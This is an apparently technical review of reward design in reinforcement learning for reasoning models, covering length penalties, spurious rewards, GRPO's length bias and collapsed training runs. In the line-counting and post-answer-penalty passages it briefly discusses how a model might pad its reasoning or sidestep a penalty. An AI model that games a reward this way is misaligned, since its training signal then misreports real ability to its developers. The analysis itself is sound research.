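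Even so, this reward caused much less trouble than the proportional one, probably because it stops rewarding extra tokens halfway to the limit. When the researchers moved the peak to the limit, responses grew until they hit it. With the peak at a tenth of the limit, responses kept shrinking and accuracy eventually declined. Peaks between 40% and 80% of the limit worked about equally well. A designer can therefore reward a moderate length without causing runaway growth, but has to know roughly what length suits the problems.

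### Counting lines of reasoning

A reward for elaborate reasoning can also have a ceiling. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 candidate reward functions and tested each by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems. Every run also included two format rewards and a reward for correct answers.

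The candidate reward with the best score counts lines of reasoning. It gives 3 points for three or more lines, 2 for two, 1 for one, and −1 if the reasoning section is missing. Three lines therefore earn as many points as the answer check gives for an exactly correct answer. Accuracy was 64.9% with this reward added and 43.8% without it. The researchers ranked candidates by F1, which also reflects how often the model gives a readable answer. F1 was 0.787 with the reward and 0.609 without it.

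This reward seems likely to encourage padding, so Ahmadi and colleagues examined the trained model's responses. The responses averaged 6.13 lines of reasoning, twice the number needed to earn the reward. Correct responses had more lines than incorrect ones (6.47 against 5.51), and a larger share of those lines contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). The researchers would expect the opposite if the model were padding its incorrect responses.

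The reward's design explains much of this. Its code ignores blank lines, so adding them would have earned nothing, and lines beyond the third earn nothing extra. Once all the responses in a group have at least three lines, the term stops affecting their advantages, just as a format reward does once every response has its tags. Filler written as ordinary sentences would still count, and the researchers say their audit doesn't rule out subtler tricks.

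It is also unclear how much the model's reasoning improved. The researchers ranked all 50 candidates on the test set, so the winner's score probably includes some luck. Their main accuracy measure also counted only answers inside the right tags. For one combination of three extra rewards, scoring answers more leniently raised accuracy from 58.5% to 67.7%. They published no lenient score for the run without extra rewards, so part of the line-counting reward's 21-point gain may have come from the model putting more answers inside the right tags.

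### Gains from rewards that contain no information

If a reward that ignores correctness improves a model, the improvement may depend more on the model than on the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label raised the score by 24.1 points. The later version of the paper reports a gain of 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers.

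The model often reasoned by writing out computer code, and it did better when it reasoned this way, even though nothing ran the code. Training could strengthen this tendency. In the Interconnects newsletter post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, co-author Nathan Lambert reports that the share of responses using code rose from about 65% to over 90% with spurious rewards. Shao and colleagues note that Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from the same rewards.

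Much of the gain may not require training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 from changing the prompt alone. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better should at least outperform the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

Researchers still disagree about how random rewards can help. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each update, helps by favouring whatever the model already does often. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. Another possibility is that the model had memorised the benchmark. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and correctly completed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.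 *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards lead Qwen2.5 to rely on memorised answers instead of general reasoning.

Memorisation can't be the full explanation, because random rewards can also help on new problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used generated arithmetic problems and several versions of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of its original training. In one test, they trained two versions on identical responses with identical random rewards. The version from the end of general training on web text gained 2.9 points on average, while a slightly later one, which had begun training on selected high-quality data, gained 13.7. The effect of the same reward therefore depends on the model's starting point. Individual runs also varied widely, so random rewards are not a dependable way to improve a model.

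The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems with one attempt at each and 63.3% with 64 attempts. The 40.0% reached after training with format and length rewards is therefore well within what the model could already do, and this training raised the 64-attempt score only to 66.7%. Xin and colleagues accept this explanation and expect little benefit for a model without such hidden ability.

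The length term could still be helping the model use that ability, since it helped beyond the format reward for three model families. A run with random rewards in the same setup would give a better idea of how much it helps. The issue extends well beyond one paper, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

### Minimal and multi-term rewards

In a small study for a bachelor's thesis, *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, Pradipta directly compared a narrow reward with richer ones. Pradipta trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 school mathematics problems, with five runs for each of three rewards.

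| Reward | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 48.4% | 287 |
| Also length and repetition | 22.8% | 412 |
| Also length, repetition and step markers | 29.9% | 385 |

The step-marker reward gave credit for phrases such as "Step 1" and "First". Almost every response from the version trained with this reward used them, but so did 64.9% of responses from the version trained only on accuracy and format. In three of the five runs with the length and repetition terms alone, training collapsed as the model learned to write long responses with little content.

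Pradipta's experiment can't support the paper's general conclusion that less is more in reward design. Its length term is based on Yeo and colleagues' cosine reward but reverses it by rewarding long correct answers more than short ones. For a correct answer, the term rises from 0.8 to 1.8 as the response grows to 500 tokens. Yeo and colleagues had already found that rewarding longer correct answers more made response length explode.

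Other differences make the comparison harder to interpret. Format had a weight of 0.2 in the simple reward and 0.05 in the others. The learning rate was 50 times the one Xin and colleagues used, which may have made every run less stable. An average that includes three collapsed runs mostly reflects how often training failed.

The reward with the most terms also did better than the middle one, so accuracy didn't simply fall as the number of terms grew. In the reward search by Ahmadi and colleagues, adding five well-chosen terms raised F1 from 0.609 to 0.795, while adding five chosen at random reduced it to 0.047. One of the random five was known to ruin training on its own. Which terms are added evidently matters more than how many, though finding good ones took 50 training runs and a test set to rank them.

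## Penalties for long reasoning

An accuracy reward gives a correct answer the same credit whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. Longer responses cost more to compute and keep users waiting longer. DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that its model sometimes overthinks simple questions.

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, estimated how much reasoning is unnecessary by measuring how much comes after a model first states its final answer. Across four reasoning models and six sets of mathematics problems, the share was nearly 45%. For a small DeepSeek model on MATH-500, the first complete answer matched the final one in 95.78% of cases. Removing all the later checking would therefore have changed only about 4% of its answers, and some of those changes might have been improvements.

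Long reasoning can even lower accuracy. When the same model hit a limit of 8,192 tokens while still reasoning, it had already written the correct answer in an average of 23% of cases across four sets of problems, but had no space left to submit it.

Cutting responses at a fixed point does much more damage. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept only the first part of a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on MATH-500 and told the model to answer at once. With three-quarters of its reasoning, the model still solved over 90% of the problems it had originally solved. With half, it solved roughly three-quarters of them, and with a quarter, nearly half. Much of the reasoning is unnecessary, but which part is unnecessary varies between responses. If the premise about confounds is right, a penalty on total length will remove useful steps along with useless ones.

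### One reward with two length terms

Most length penalties fit a single formula. Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ the length of the response and $L$ the maximum length:

$$R = c + \alpha\, c\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right) - \beta\,(1 - c)\,\frac{\ell}{L}$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets a bonus for brevity in right answers, and $\beta$ sets a penalty for length in wrong ones. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a group of four responses scores as follows:

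| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 1.24 | +1.14 |
| Right, 8,000 tokens | 1.06 | +0.84 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.02 | −0.94 |
| Wrong, 8,000 tokens | −0.08 | −1.04 |

In this mixed group, both right answers gain, both wrong ones lose, and length makes only a small difference. If all four responses are wrong, however, and take 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, GRPO's rescaling gives the shortest an advantage of +1.34 and the longest −1.34, whether $\beta$ is 0.1 or 0.01. Giving up early then gets a larger advantage than the short right answer did in the mixed group.

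Suppose that on a hard problem an attempt of 8,000 tokens occasionally succeeds and one of 2,000 tokens never does. If the long attempt succeeds 5% of the time, 44% of groups of sixteen attempts contain no right answer, and in those groups the update favors giving up. A designer who looked only at average reward would see little danger, because the long attempt earns more on average as long as it succeeds at least 5.3% of the time.

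The bonus for right answers also trades accuracy for shorter responses. With the same numbers, a policy that solves a problem 90% of the time in 8,000 tokens would earn as much on average by solving it 77% of the time in 2,000. A designer who chooses $\alpha = 0.3$ accepts this tradeoff but may not notice it.

### Five runs, four collapses

Lee and colleagues tested these weights on Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. They trained it with GRPO for 1,200 steps, using groups of sixteen responses, and varied $\beta$ while keeping $\alpha$ at 0.3. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 and used an average of 5,553 tokens per response. The table shows accuracy and average tokens at three points in each run.

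| Run | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| β = 0, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| β = 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| β = 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| β = 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

All three runs with $\beta$ above 0 collapsed, as did one of the two runs with $\beta = 0$. Lee and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a continuous length penalty on wrong answers. They argue that the penalty steadily makes wrong responses shorter in groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and that in groups with only wrong answers, GRPO turns tiny differences in length into very large updates. They treat the collapse at $\beta = 0$ as a separate, random failure that occurs when right answers become too short.

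Five runs are too few to support this. If $\beta$ made no difference and four of the five runs were going to collapse anyway, the survivor would be one of the $\beta = 0$ runs 40% of the time. The second run at $\beta = 0$ also looks almost the same as the run at 0.01 until step 400 and ends with lower accuracy.

A more serious problem is the sign of the penalty. The analysis assumes that a wrong answer loses more reward as it gets longer, as in the formula above, but the reward that Lee and colleagues print for a wrong answer is $-\beta(1 - \ell/L)$. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens loses $0.8\beta$ and one of 8,000 loses $0.2\beta$, so the longer one scores higher. Their appendix, which lists the exact formulas, has the same sign.

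If the three runs used the formula as printed, they all rewarded wrong answers for being longer, so the proposed explanation cannot be right. The more likely cause would then be the bonus for short right answers, which all five runs shared. That would also fit the timing, because the run with the largest $\beta$ would have had the most pressure against shortening, and it collapsed last. But each setting had only one run, so the order may be chance.

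Results from other rewards support the same conclusion. GRPO-LEAD, an earlier method, rewards right answers less as they get longer but gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, and accuracy still fell to 55.8%. One run clearly penalized long wrong answers by subtracting $0.3\,\ell/L$ from the reward for every response, and it ended at 68.0% with 561 tokens. But it penalized long right answers equally, so the run can't be used to separate the two effects. A run with an accuracy reward and no length term stayed at 88.8%. Lee and colleagues count collapses in 8 of 8 methods that penalize wrong answers continuously and in 1 of 6 others. That adds up to 14 methods, but they describe only 11 configurations.

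Lee and colleagues also wrongly state that advantages diverge to infinity as the lengths in an all-wrong group become nearly equal. Advantages can't exceed 3.87 in a group of sixteen, and in the group of two that the proof considers, each is exactly 1 in size. Even a tiny penalty does get full weight in all-wrong groups, but they estimate that these are only 2.8% of groups on problems the policy solves 20% of the time.

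Groups in which every answer is right may do more damage. If the policy solves a problem 95% of the time, 44% of groups of sixteen contain only right answers, and in those groups the brevity bonus alone determines the update. Training keeps shortening responses until the policy starts to fail, and by then it may have lost the tendency to reason at length.

Even the run that did not collapse did badly on harder tests. Its accuracy fell from 30.0% to 10.0% on AIME 2025 and from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a larger set of competition problems. Some of the collapsed runs scored about as low on both. Most of this loss did not show up on MATH-500.

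Lee and colleagues' remedy is to change the bonus during training. They give no length penalty to wrong answers, measure right ones against a budget based on their recent average length, and reduce $\alpha$ whenever accuracy drops by more than two percentage points. One run ended with 88.4% accuracy on MATH-500 and 2,134 tokens. On the easiest problems, responses shrank from 2,814 tokens to 603 with no loss of accuracy, but on the hardest, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues also adjust the penalty during training, arguing that fixed penalties are hard to tune and don't adapt as the policy's abilities change.

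Some designers deliberately reward longer wrong answers, which brings back the incentive to pad. Yeo and colleagues did this with the cosine reward, and Microsoft did it in Phi-4-reasoning. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes another such reward in a system called AutoThink.

### Bonuses for right answers only

If wrong answers carry no length penalty, a policy can't increase its reward by giving shorter wrong answers. Han and colleagues compare the length of each correct response with the shortest and longest correct responses to the same problem. The shortest gets the largest bonus, the longest gets a small fixed one, and wrong answers get none.

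They also lacked short examples. When they sampled 500 answers to one problem, almost none were under 1,000 tokens, so the bonus had little to reinforce. They therefore cut some responses off partway through the reasoning, added a sentence telling the model to answer, and included the results in the group. Both the cuts and the bonus affect the outcome, so the gains aren't due to the reward alone.

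With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 75.2% accuracy on five mathematics tests, compared with 76.0% for DAPO, the algorithm it builds on, and 74.5% for the model before training. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method scored 63.3% and DAPO 61.1%. Responses were shorter with both models.

A length bonus for right answers can still penalize some of them. Suppose fifteen of sixteen responses are right and those fifteen average 5,000 tokens, with $\alpha = 0.3$ and a limit of 10,000 tokens. The mean reward across all sixteen is about 1.08. A right response of 8,000 tokens gets a reward of 1.06, so its advantage is negative and training makes it less likely.

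Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, prevent this by adjusting the advantages after GRPO has computed them. They raise the advantage of every correct response to at least the smallest positive value in the group, and cap the advantage of every wrong response at zero. The cap is necessary because they give a reward of −1 to responses that exceed the length limit, which can lower the group's average reward enough to give an ordinary wrong answer a positive advantage.

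This method also gives less credit to text that follows the first correct answer. Compared with plain GRPO, it shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's responses by about a third on AIME 2024 and 2025. Accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.7% on AIME 2024 and from 42.0% to 39.2% on AIME 2025, but rose by 1.0 and 2.4 points on two easier tests. Tan and colleagues say their aggressive shortening may remove steps that hard problems require, which would follow from the premise about confounds.

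### Separating length from accuracy

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, trace part of the trouble to the group average. If a right answer earns $1 - \gamma\ell$ and a wrong one earns 0, then before any division by the standard deviation a right response has an advantage of

$$(1 - p) - \gamma\,(\ell - p\,\bar\ell)$$

where $p$ is the fraction of responses that are right and $\bar\ell$ is their average length. The formula compares the response's length with $p\,\bar\ell$ instead of $\bar\ell$. On a hard problem where a quarter of the responses are right, a response of average length loses as much as if it were four times too long.

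For a response of average length, the expression simplifies to $(1 - p)(1 - \gamma\bar\ell)$. The penalty weakens the signal for a right answer but doesn't reverse it unless $\gamma\bar\ell$ exceeds 1. GRPO's division removes this effect when all the right responses have the same length, because rewards of 0.6 and 0 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. The problem that Peng and colleagues describe therefore matters most for algorithms without this division.

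Their fix is to compute two advantages and then combine them:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{acc}} - \beta A_i^{\text{len}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the overall weight on length, not the weight on wrong answers. The length advantage compares correct responses only with each other and is zero for wrong ones. The method also multiplies this advantage by the fraction of the group that is correct, so the pressure to be brief is weaker on hard problems. $\beta$ now controls the strength of the length term because the algorithm compares each response with the average of the others and doesn't divide the combined reward by its standard deviation.

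One experiment compared three ways of training a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. When rewarded for accuracy alone, the model averaged 68.1% on four tests and used 6,061 tokens. With a linear length penalty under ordinary GRPO, it averaged 64.6% and 4,747 tokens. With the separated advantages, it averaged 68.5% and 4,908 tokens. A second model showed the same pattern.

The linear penalty reduced accuracy most on the easiest test, although Peng and colleagues emphasize its effect on hard problems. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 85.1% to 76.1% as responses shrank from 1,921 tokens to 421, while accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 25.0% to 23.3%. With the second model, the penalty cut accuracy on school mathematics from 87.2% to 77.2%, and responses averaged 224 tokens.

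Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found something similar when they tested an earlier method by Arora and Zanette that penalizes length only in right answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed at about 41%, the same as with plain GRPO. On the easier MATH-500, it fell from 87.2% to 76.0% with a weak penalty and to 60.5% with a stronger one. This is probably because a policy solves easy problems nearly every time, so most groups contain only right answers, whose rewards differ only by length.

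In Peng and colleagues' experiments, adjusting for difficulty mattered more for accuracy than separating the advantages. Without the adjustment, accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped from 26.5% to 21.9%. Without the separation, it dropped to 25.4%, but responses were longer on both benchmarks in the comparison. When they varied the weight on length, the best AIME score was 24.9%, lower than the 26.5% in their main result, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

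### Multiplying instead of adding

Li, Lou and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor that falls with length:

$$R' = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the responses in the group, and $\alpha$ is set to 0.33. A right answer of average length gets a reward of 0.75, one half as long gets 0.86, and one twice as long gets 0.60. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length. When the correctness reward is 0 or 1, multiplying it by the length factor is therefore equivalent to giving a bonus for short right answers.

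Whether a length penalty is added to the reward or multiplied into it matters more when rewards are graded, as when a learned reward model scores chat replies that aren't simply right or wrong. If the penalty is added, a poor reply can make up for its low score by being short, which a multiplied penalty prevents. Training Qwen3-8B with a learned reward model raised its score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled the average reply from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With the reward multiplied by a length penalty, the score rose to 92.8 and replies averaged 1,178 tokens.

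To help protect accuracy, the researchers also discard groups in which every response gets the top reward, so length alone never decides an update there. For the same reason, they choose the strongest $\alpha$ that almost always leaves a top-scoring response of average length with an advantage of at least zero. When they instead tried penalties added to the reward, the policy quickly shortened its responses and its task reward fell at every weight they tried.

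A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the multiplied reward scored higher than one trained with plain GRPO on all four mathematics tests. On AIME 2024, it scored 60.1% using 7,923 tokens, while the GRPO model scored 57.1% using 11,079. The researchers suggest that shorter responses concentrate the training signal on the steps that matter. On a programming benchmark, the model trained with the multiplied reward scored 41.6%, compared with 42.4% for the GRPO model, but used about 30% fewer tokens.

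### Penalizing particular steps

One objection to a length penalty is that it treats useful and useless tokens alike, so a designer can try to tell them apart. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the reasoning into chunks of roughly equal length and, after each one, measure the probability the policy assigns to the correct answer. Most chunks change this probability little or not at all, and only 4% change it a lot.

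One method penalizes a correct response if it is longer than the median correct response to the same problem. It divides the penalty among the response's chunks, giving most of it to those that did least to raise the probability of the correct answer. The method needs no separate judge, but it needs the reference answer and extra computation for every chunk.

With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five tests rose from 47.7% to 53.4%, while its responses shrank from 9,775 tokens to 3,486. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 64.2% to 66.8% with about half the tokens. Both comparisons are with the same models before training. The main results don't include a run trained with only an accuracy reward, which might have scored higher.

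The measure also penalizes checking too heavily. A check that finds no mistake doesn't raise the probability of the correct answer much, so it receives a large share of the penalty. But a model can't predict which checks will find a mistake. Since most checks find nothing, training may discourage checking in general.

Chang and colleagues penalize only the text after the final answer first appears. They report that this shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's responses by 56.7% and improved accuracy. The penalty does not apply to the steps that lead up to the answer, although a model could presumably avoid it by rechecking its work before writing the answer.

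### Asking for a particular length

The methods so far reward brevity without saying how short a response should be. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to meet it. The first version of their reward subtracts the distance from the target:

$$R = c - 0.0003\,|\ell_{\text{target}} - \ell|$$

Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, whether the response is too long or too short. This reward applies a continuous length term to both right and wrong answers, yet training didn't collapse in 700 steps. When every response in a group is wrong, the policy still learns only about length, but it learns to hit a target that varies from prompt to prompt, so the reward doesn't push it to keep getting shorter. Lee and colleagues' conclusion about wrong answers therefore can't hold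 for every continuous length term.

In a second version, the target is a maximum length. A right answer of exactly the target length earns 0.5. The reward rises toward 1 as the response gets shorter and falls to 0 as the response exceeds the target. Wrong answers earn 0. Aggarwal and Welleck trained this version for another 120 steps, starting from the model trained with the first version.

The exact version scored about 1% below a model trained under the same 4,000-token limit without length control, and most of that difference was on AIME problems. The maximum version matched that model. Average lengths came within about 3% of the target on mathematics and within 20–40% on other subjects. Individual responses missed it by more, since overshoots and undershoots cancel in an average. On mathematics, the typical error (the root mean square) was 18%, and further training reduced it to 10%.

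The comparison model had the same short limit, so these figures don't show how much the limit itself reduced performance. In the tests by Li, Li and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter L1 models averaged 59.0% with about 3,260 tokens, while the original model averaged 64.2% with 8,283. Someone using L1 can choose a longer target for a hard problem, up to the lengths it was trained on, but must first judge how hard the problem is.

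### Length terms in laboratory reports

Moonshot AI used an early and influential length term to train Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from January 2025. It compares each response with the shortest and longest in its group:

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

A correct answer receives this value, which ranges from +0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer receives the value only if it is negative and otherwise receives 0, so short wrong answers get no bonus. The training reward is the accuracy reward plus this term multiplied by an adjustable weight.

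The length term depends only on where each response falls between the shortest and the longest, so the shortest and longest right responses differ by a full point before weighting even if they are only ten tokens apart. If four wrong responses take 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, GRPO gives the longest an advantage of −1.63, close to the lowest possible for a group of four.

Li, Lou and colleagues tried this reward but left it out of their results because training collapsed. They attribute the collapse to adding a length term even when the answer is wrong. Their setup differed from Moonshot's, however. Moonshot's algorithm subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, and Moonshot left out the length term at first because it could slow early progress.

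Moonshot also used several methods to turn its long-reasoning model into one that gives short responses. On AIME, the best short version scored 60.8%, compared with 77.5% for the long version. The loss was much smaller on MATH-500, an easier test, where the scores were 94.6% and 96.2%.

Later in 2025, *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report*, on a small model from the phone maker vivo, described a length penalty applied only to correct responses. The developers limit the penalty's size and adjust its weight during training to keep it from fading too quickly and making training unstable. They say it significantly reduced the average length of responses.

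The Korean company Naver added length control after its main stage of training with verifiable rewards, which let the model learn to solve problems before it learned to use fewer tokens. According to *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Naver used L1's exact reward for about 300 steps and then its maximum reward for about 100, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Naver's stated aim was to let users control a costly model, and that aim doesn't depend on length being a sign of quality.

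### What the repairs cost

The table compares each method with a run trained without a length penalty. Reinforcement learning usually raises accuracy even without one, so a comparison with the model before training would make the penalty look better than it is. Each entry gives accuracy and average token count. AIME results are from the 2025 exam, except those of Han and colleagues, which are from the 2024 exam.

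| Method | MATH-500 without | MATH-500 with | AIME without | AIME with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for right answers and cut-off attempts (Han and colleagues, 7B) | 91.6%, 2,720 | 91.2%, 2,091 | 53.3%, 8,414 | 54.0%, 7,981 |
| Adjusted advantages (Tan and colleagues, 7B) | 93.4%, 3,527 | 94.4%, 2,318 | 42.0%, 10,709 | 39.2%, 7,092 |
| Separate advantages (Peng and colleagues, 1.5B) | 86.1%, 4,166 | 86.2%, 3,248 | 25.0%, 11,202 | 26.5%, 9,616 |
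| Multiplied reward (Li and colleagues, 7B) | 92.1%, 5,006 | 94.0%, 1,764 | 44.7%, 12,540 | 46.9%, 8,582 |
| Adaptive bonus (Lee and colleagues, 1.7B) | 88.8%, 4,091 | 88.4%, 2,134 | 33.3%, 11,836 | 36.7%, 8,922 |

On MATH-500, these methods shortened responses by 22–65% and reduced accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The AIME results are less certain because each edition has only 30 problems. Lee and colleagues attempted each problem once, so their gain of 3.4 points is one more correct answer. Still, only one of the five methods clearly lost accuracy on AIME. A length penalty can evidently shorten responses without making a policy skip steps it needs, which counts against the strongest version of the premise about confounds.

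These figures come from each method's own developers, who had good reason to tune it carefully. Tan and colleagues, for example, chose the checkpoint with the best balance of length and accuracy. Results from other teams are sometimes worse. LC-R1, an earlier method that rewards brevity in correct answers, is a baseline in four of these papers. On MATH-500, three of the teams found its 7-billion-parameter version scored 3.0 to 4.4 points below the original model, while Tan and colleagues found it scored 0.6 points above.

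## How length changes when the reward does not mention it

Even when the reward covers only correct answers and format, other parts of training can favor longer or shorter responses. The formula that turns rewards into updates may weight responses by their length, and the software cuts off any response that reaches a length limit. The choice of problems also affects length, since some are easy to answer without writing out any reasoning. If responses grow because of a quirk in the formula, their growth is poor evidence that useful length develops without being rewarded.

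### Dividing by the number of tokens

In its original form, GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group. Leaving out the limits on the size of an update, it changes the model by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t})$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$ and $o_{i,t}$ is its token number $t$. Without the factor $1/|o_i|$, every token would get the full advantage. With it, the tokens of a response share one advantage between them, so each token in a long response gets less:

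| Response | Advantage | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 |

Dividing each answer's loss by its length has the same effect as multiplying its advantage by 1/length. If one answer is ten times as long as another, training pushes the long one down a tenth as hard per token when both are wrong, and pushes the short one up ten times as hard per token when both are right. Training therefore favors longer wrong answers over shorter ones, although the reward gives every wrong answer the same 0.

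*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this bias explains part of the growth in length that many people had taken as a sign of better reasoning. The paper's corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. In code, it divides every response's total loss by the same constant, such as the maximum length.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Responses grew longer under both algorithms as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the rise in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the benchmarks substantially shorter, without reducing accuracy. The paper plots the lengths but does not report averages.

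This supports a modest version of the claim. Responses also grew under Dr. GRPO, so some of the growth doesn't depend on dividing by length. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, which changes how much easy and hard problems count, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change. Dr. GRPO's best-known result, 43.3% on AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter model, has no matching GRPO run. That model averaged 51.4% on five tests, compared with 38.2% before training when given its best prompt.

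Liu, Chen and colleagues also measured the length of R1-Zero's own responses to 500 competition problems, leaving out those that reached the length limit. Average length, apparently in characters, was about eight times that of the base model for both right answers (4,965, up from 621) and wrong ones (8,206, up from 1,039). If the division had caused most of the growth, wrong answers should have grown faster than right ones. The comparison is rough because R1-Zero solves many problems that the base model failed, so the right and wrong groups contain different problems for the two models.

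Longer reasoning is also not necessarily better. The base model wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. The researchers took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reconsidered its work, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses in which it reconsidered with the rest. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reconsideration were no more accurate.

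### Which formula DeepSeek used

The GRPO objective in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, and neither does the one in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published a month earlier. But *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), published a year later, includes the division when it reviews GRPO. DeepSeek may have changed its algorithm, or it may have written the earlier formulas loosely.

The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* may be loosely written. It limits the change in the probability of the whole response, but *DeepSeek-R1* warns that too strict a limit cuts off the training signal "for a significant number of tokens", which suggests a limit on each token. This is weak evidence, since a limit on whole responses would also cut off the signal for tokens.

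Code does not always match the published formula. The standard formula for PPO does not divide by length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined do. One of these was from Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers suspect that programmers carried the division over from ordinary language-model training, where it is harmless because every text fills a window of fixed length. It is not known whether the code that trained R1-Zero had the same bias.

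### How much the division matters

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that a longer response has more tokens to sum over as well as a larger number to divide by. This is correct. In the table above, the long and short wrong answers both lose 1 in total (1,000 × 0.001 and 100 × 0.01). But the bias remains, because the gradient of the expected reward requires the long answer to lose ten times as much as the short one, as it would without the division.

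In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) give a better reason to expect a small effect. They accept that GRPO has the bias but call its impact "not very significant", because right and wrong responses contribute about equally to each update. GRPO's advantages add up to zero in every group, so if right and wrong answers have similar lengths, the extra push toward short right answers cancels the extra push away from short wrong ones, as in the table.

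The cancellation fails when wrong answers are longer, which they usually are. If right answers take 1,000 tokens and wrong ones 4,000, the division pushes each token of a wrong answer down only a quarter as hard as it pushes each token of a right answer up. Liu, Yin and colleagues argue for their view of how large the division's effect is, but they didn't measure it by testing GRPO with and without the division.

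Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, provide some evidence that the growth in length comes from training on wrong answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, right answers became slightly longer, while wrong ones first shrank and then grew substantially. When the researchers trained only on the right answers, neither kind changed much in length, but the model solved fewer puzzles (53.6%, against 71.4% with GRPO). They didn't try keeping the wrong answers and dropping the division, so the experiment doesn't show whether the division is responsible for the growth.

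The size of the effect probably depends on how much a model's responses to the same problem vary in length. If they have similar lengths, dividing by length is almost the same as dividing by a constant. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, measured this variation. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the standard deviation was 110% of the mean. Training with division by length was unstable, and wrong answers were much longer than right ones. For a small DeepSeek model that had already learned to write long reasoning, the standard deviation was 45% of the mean, and training was stable.

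### The opposite effect in GSPO

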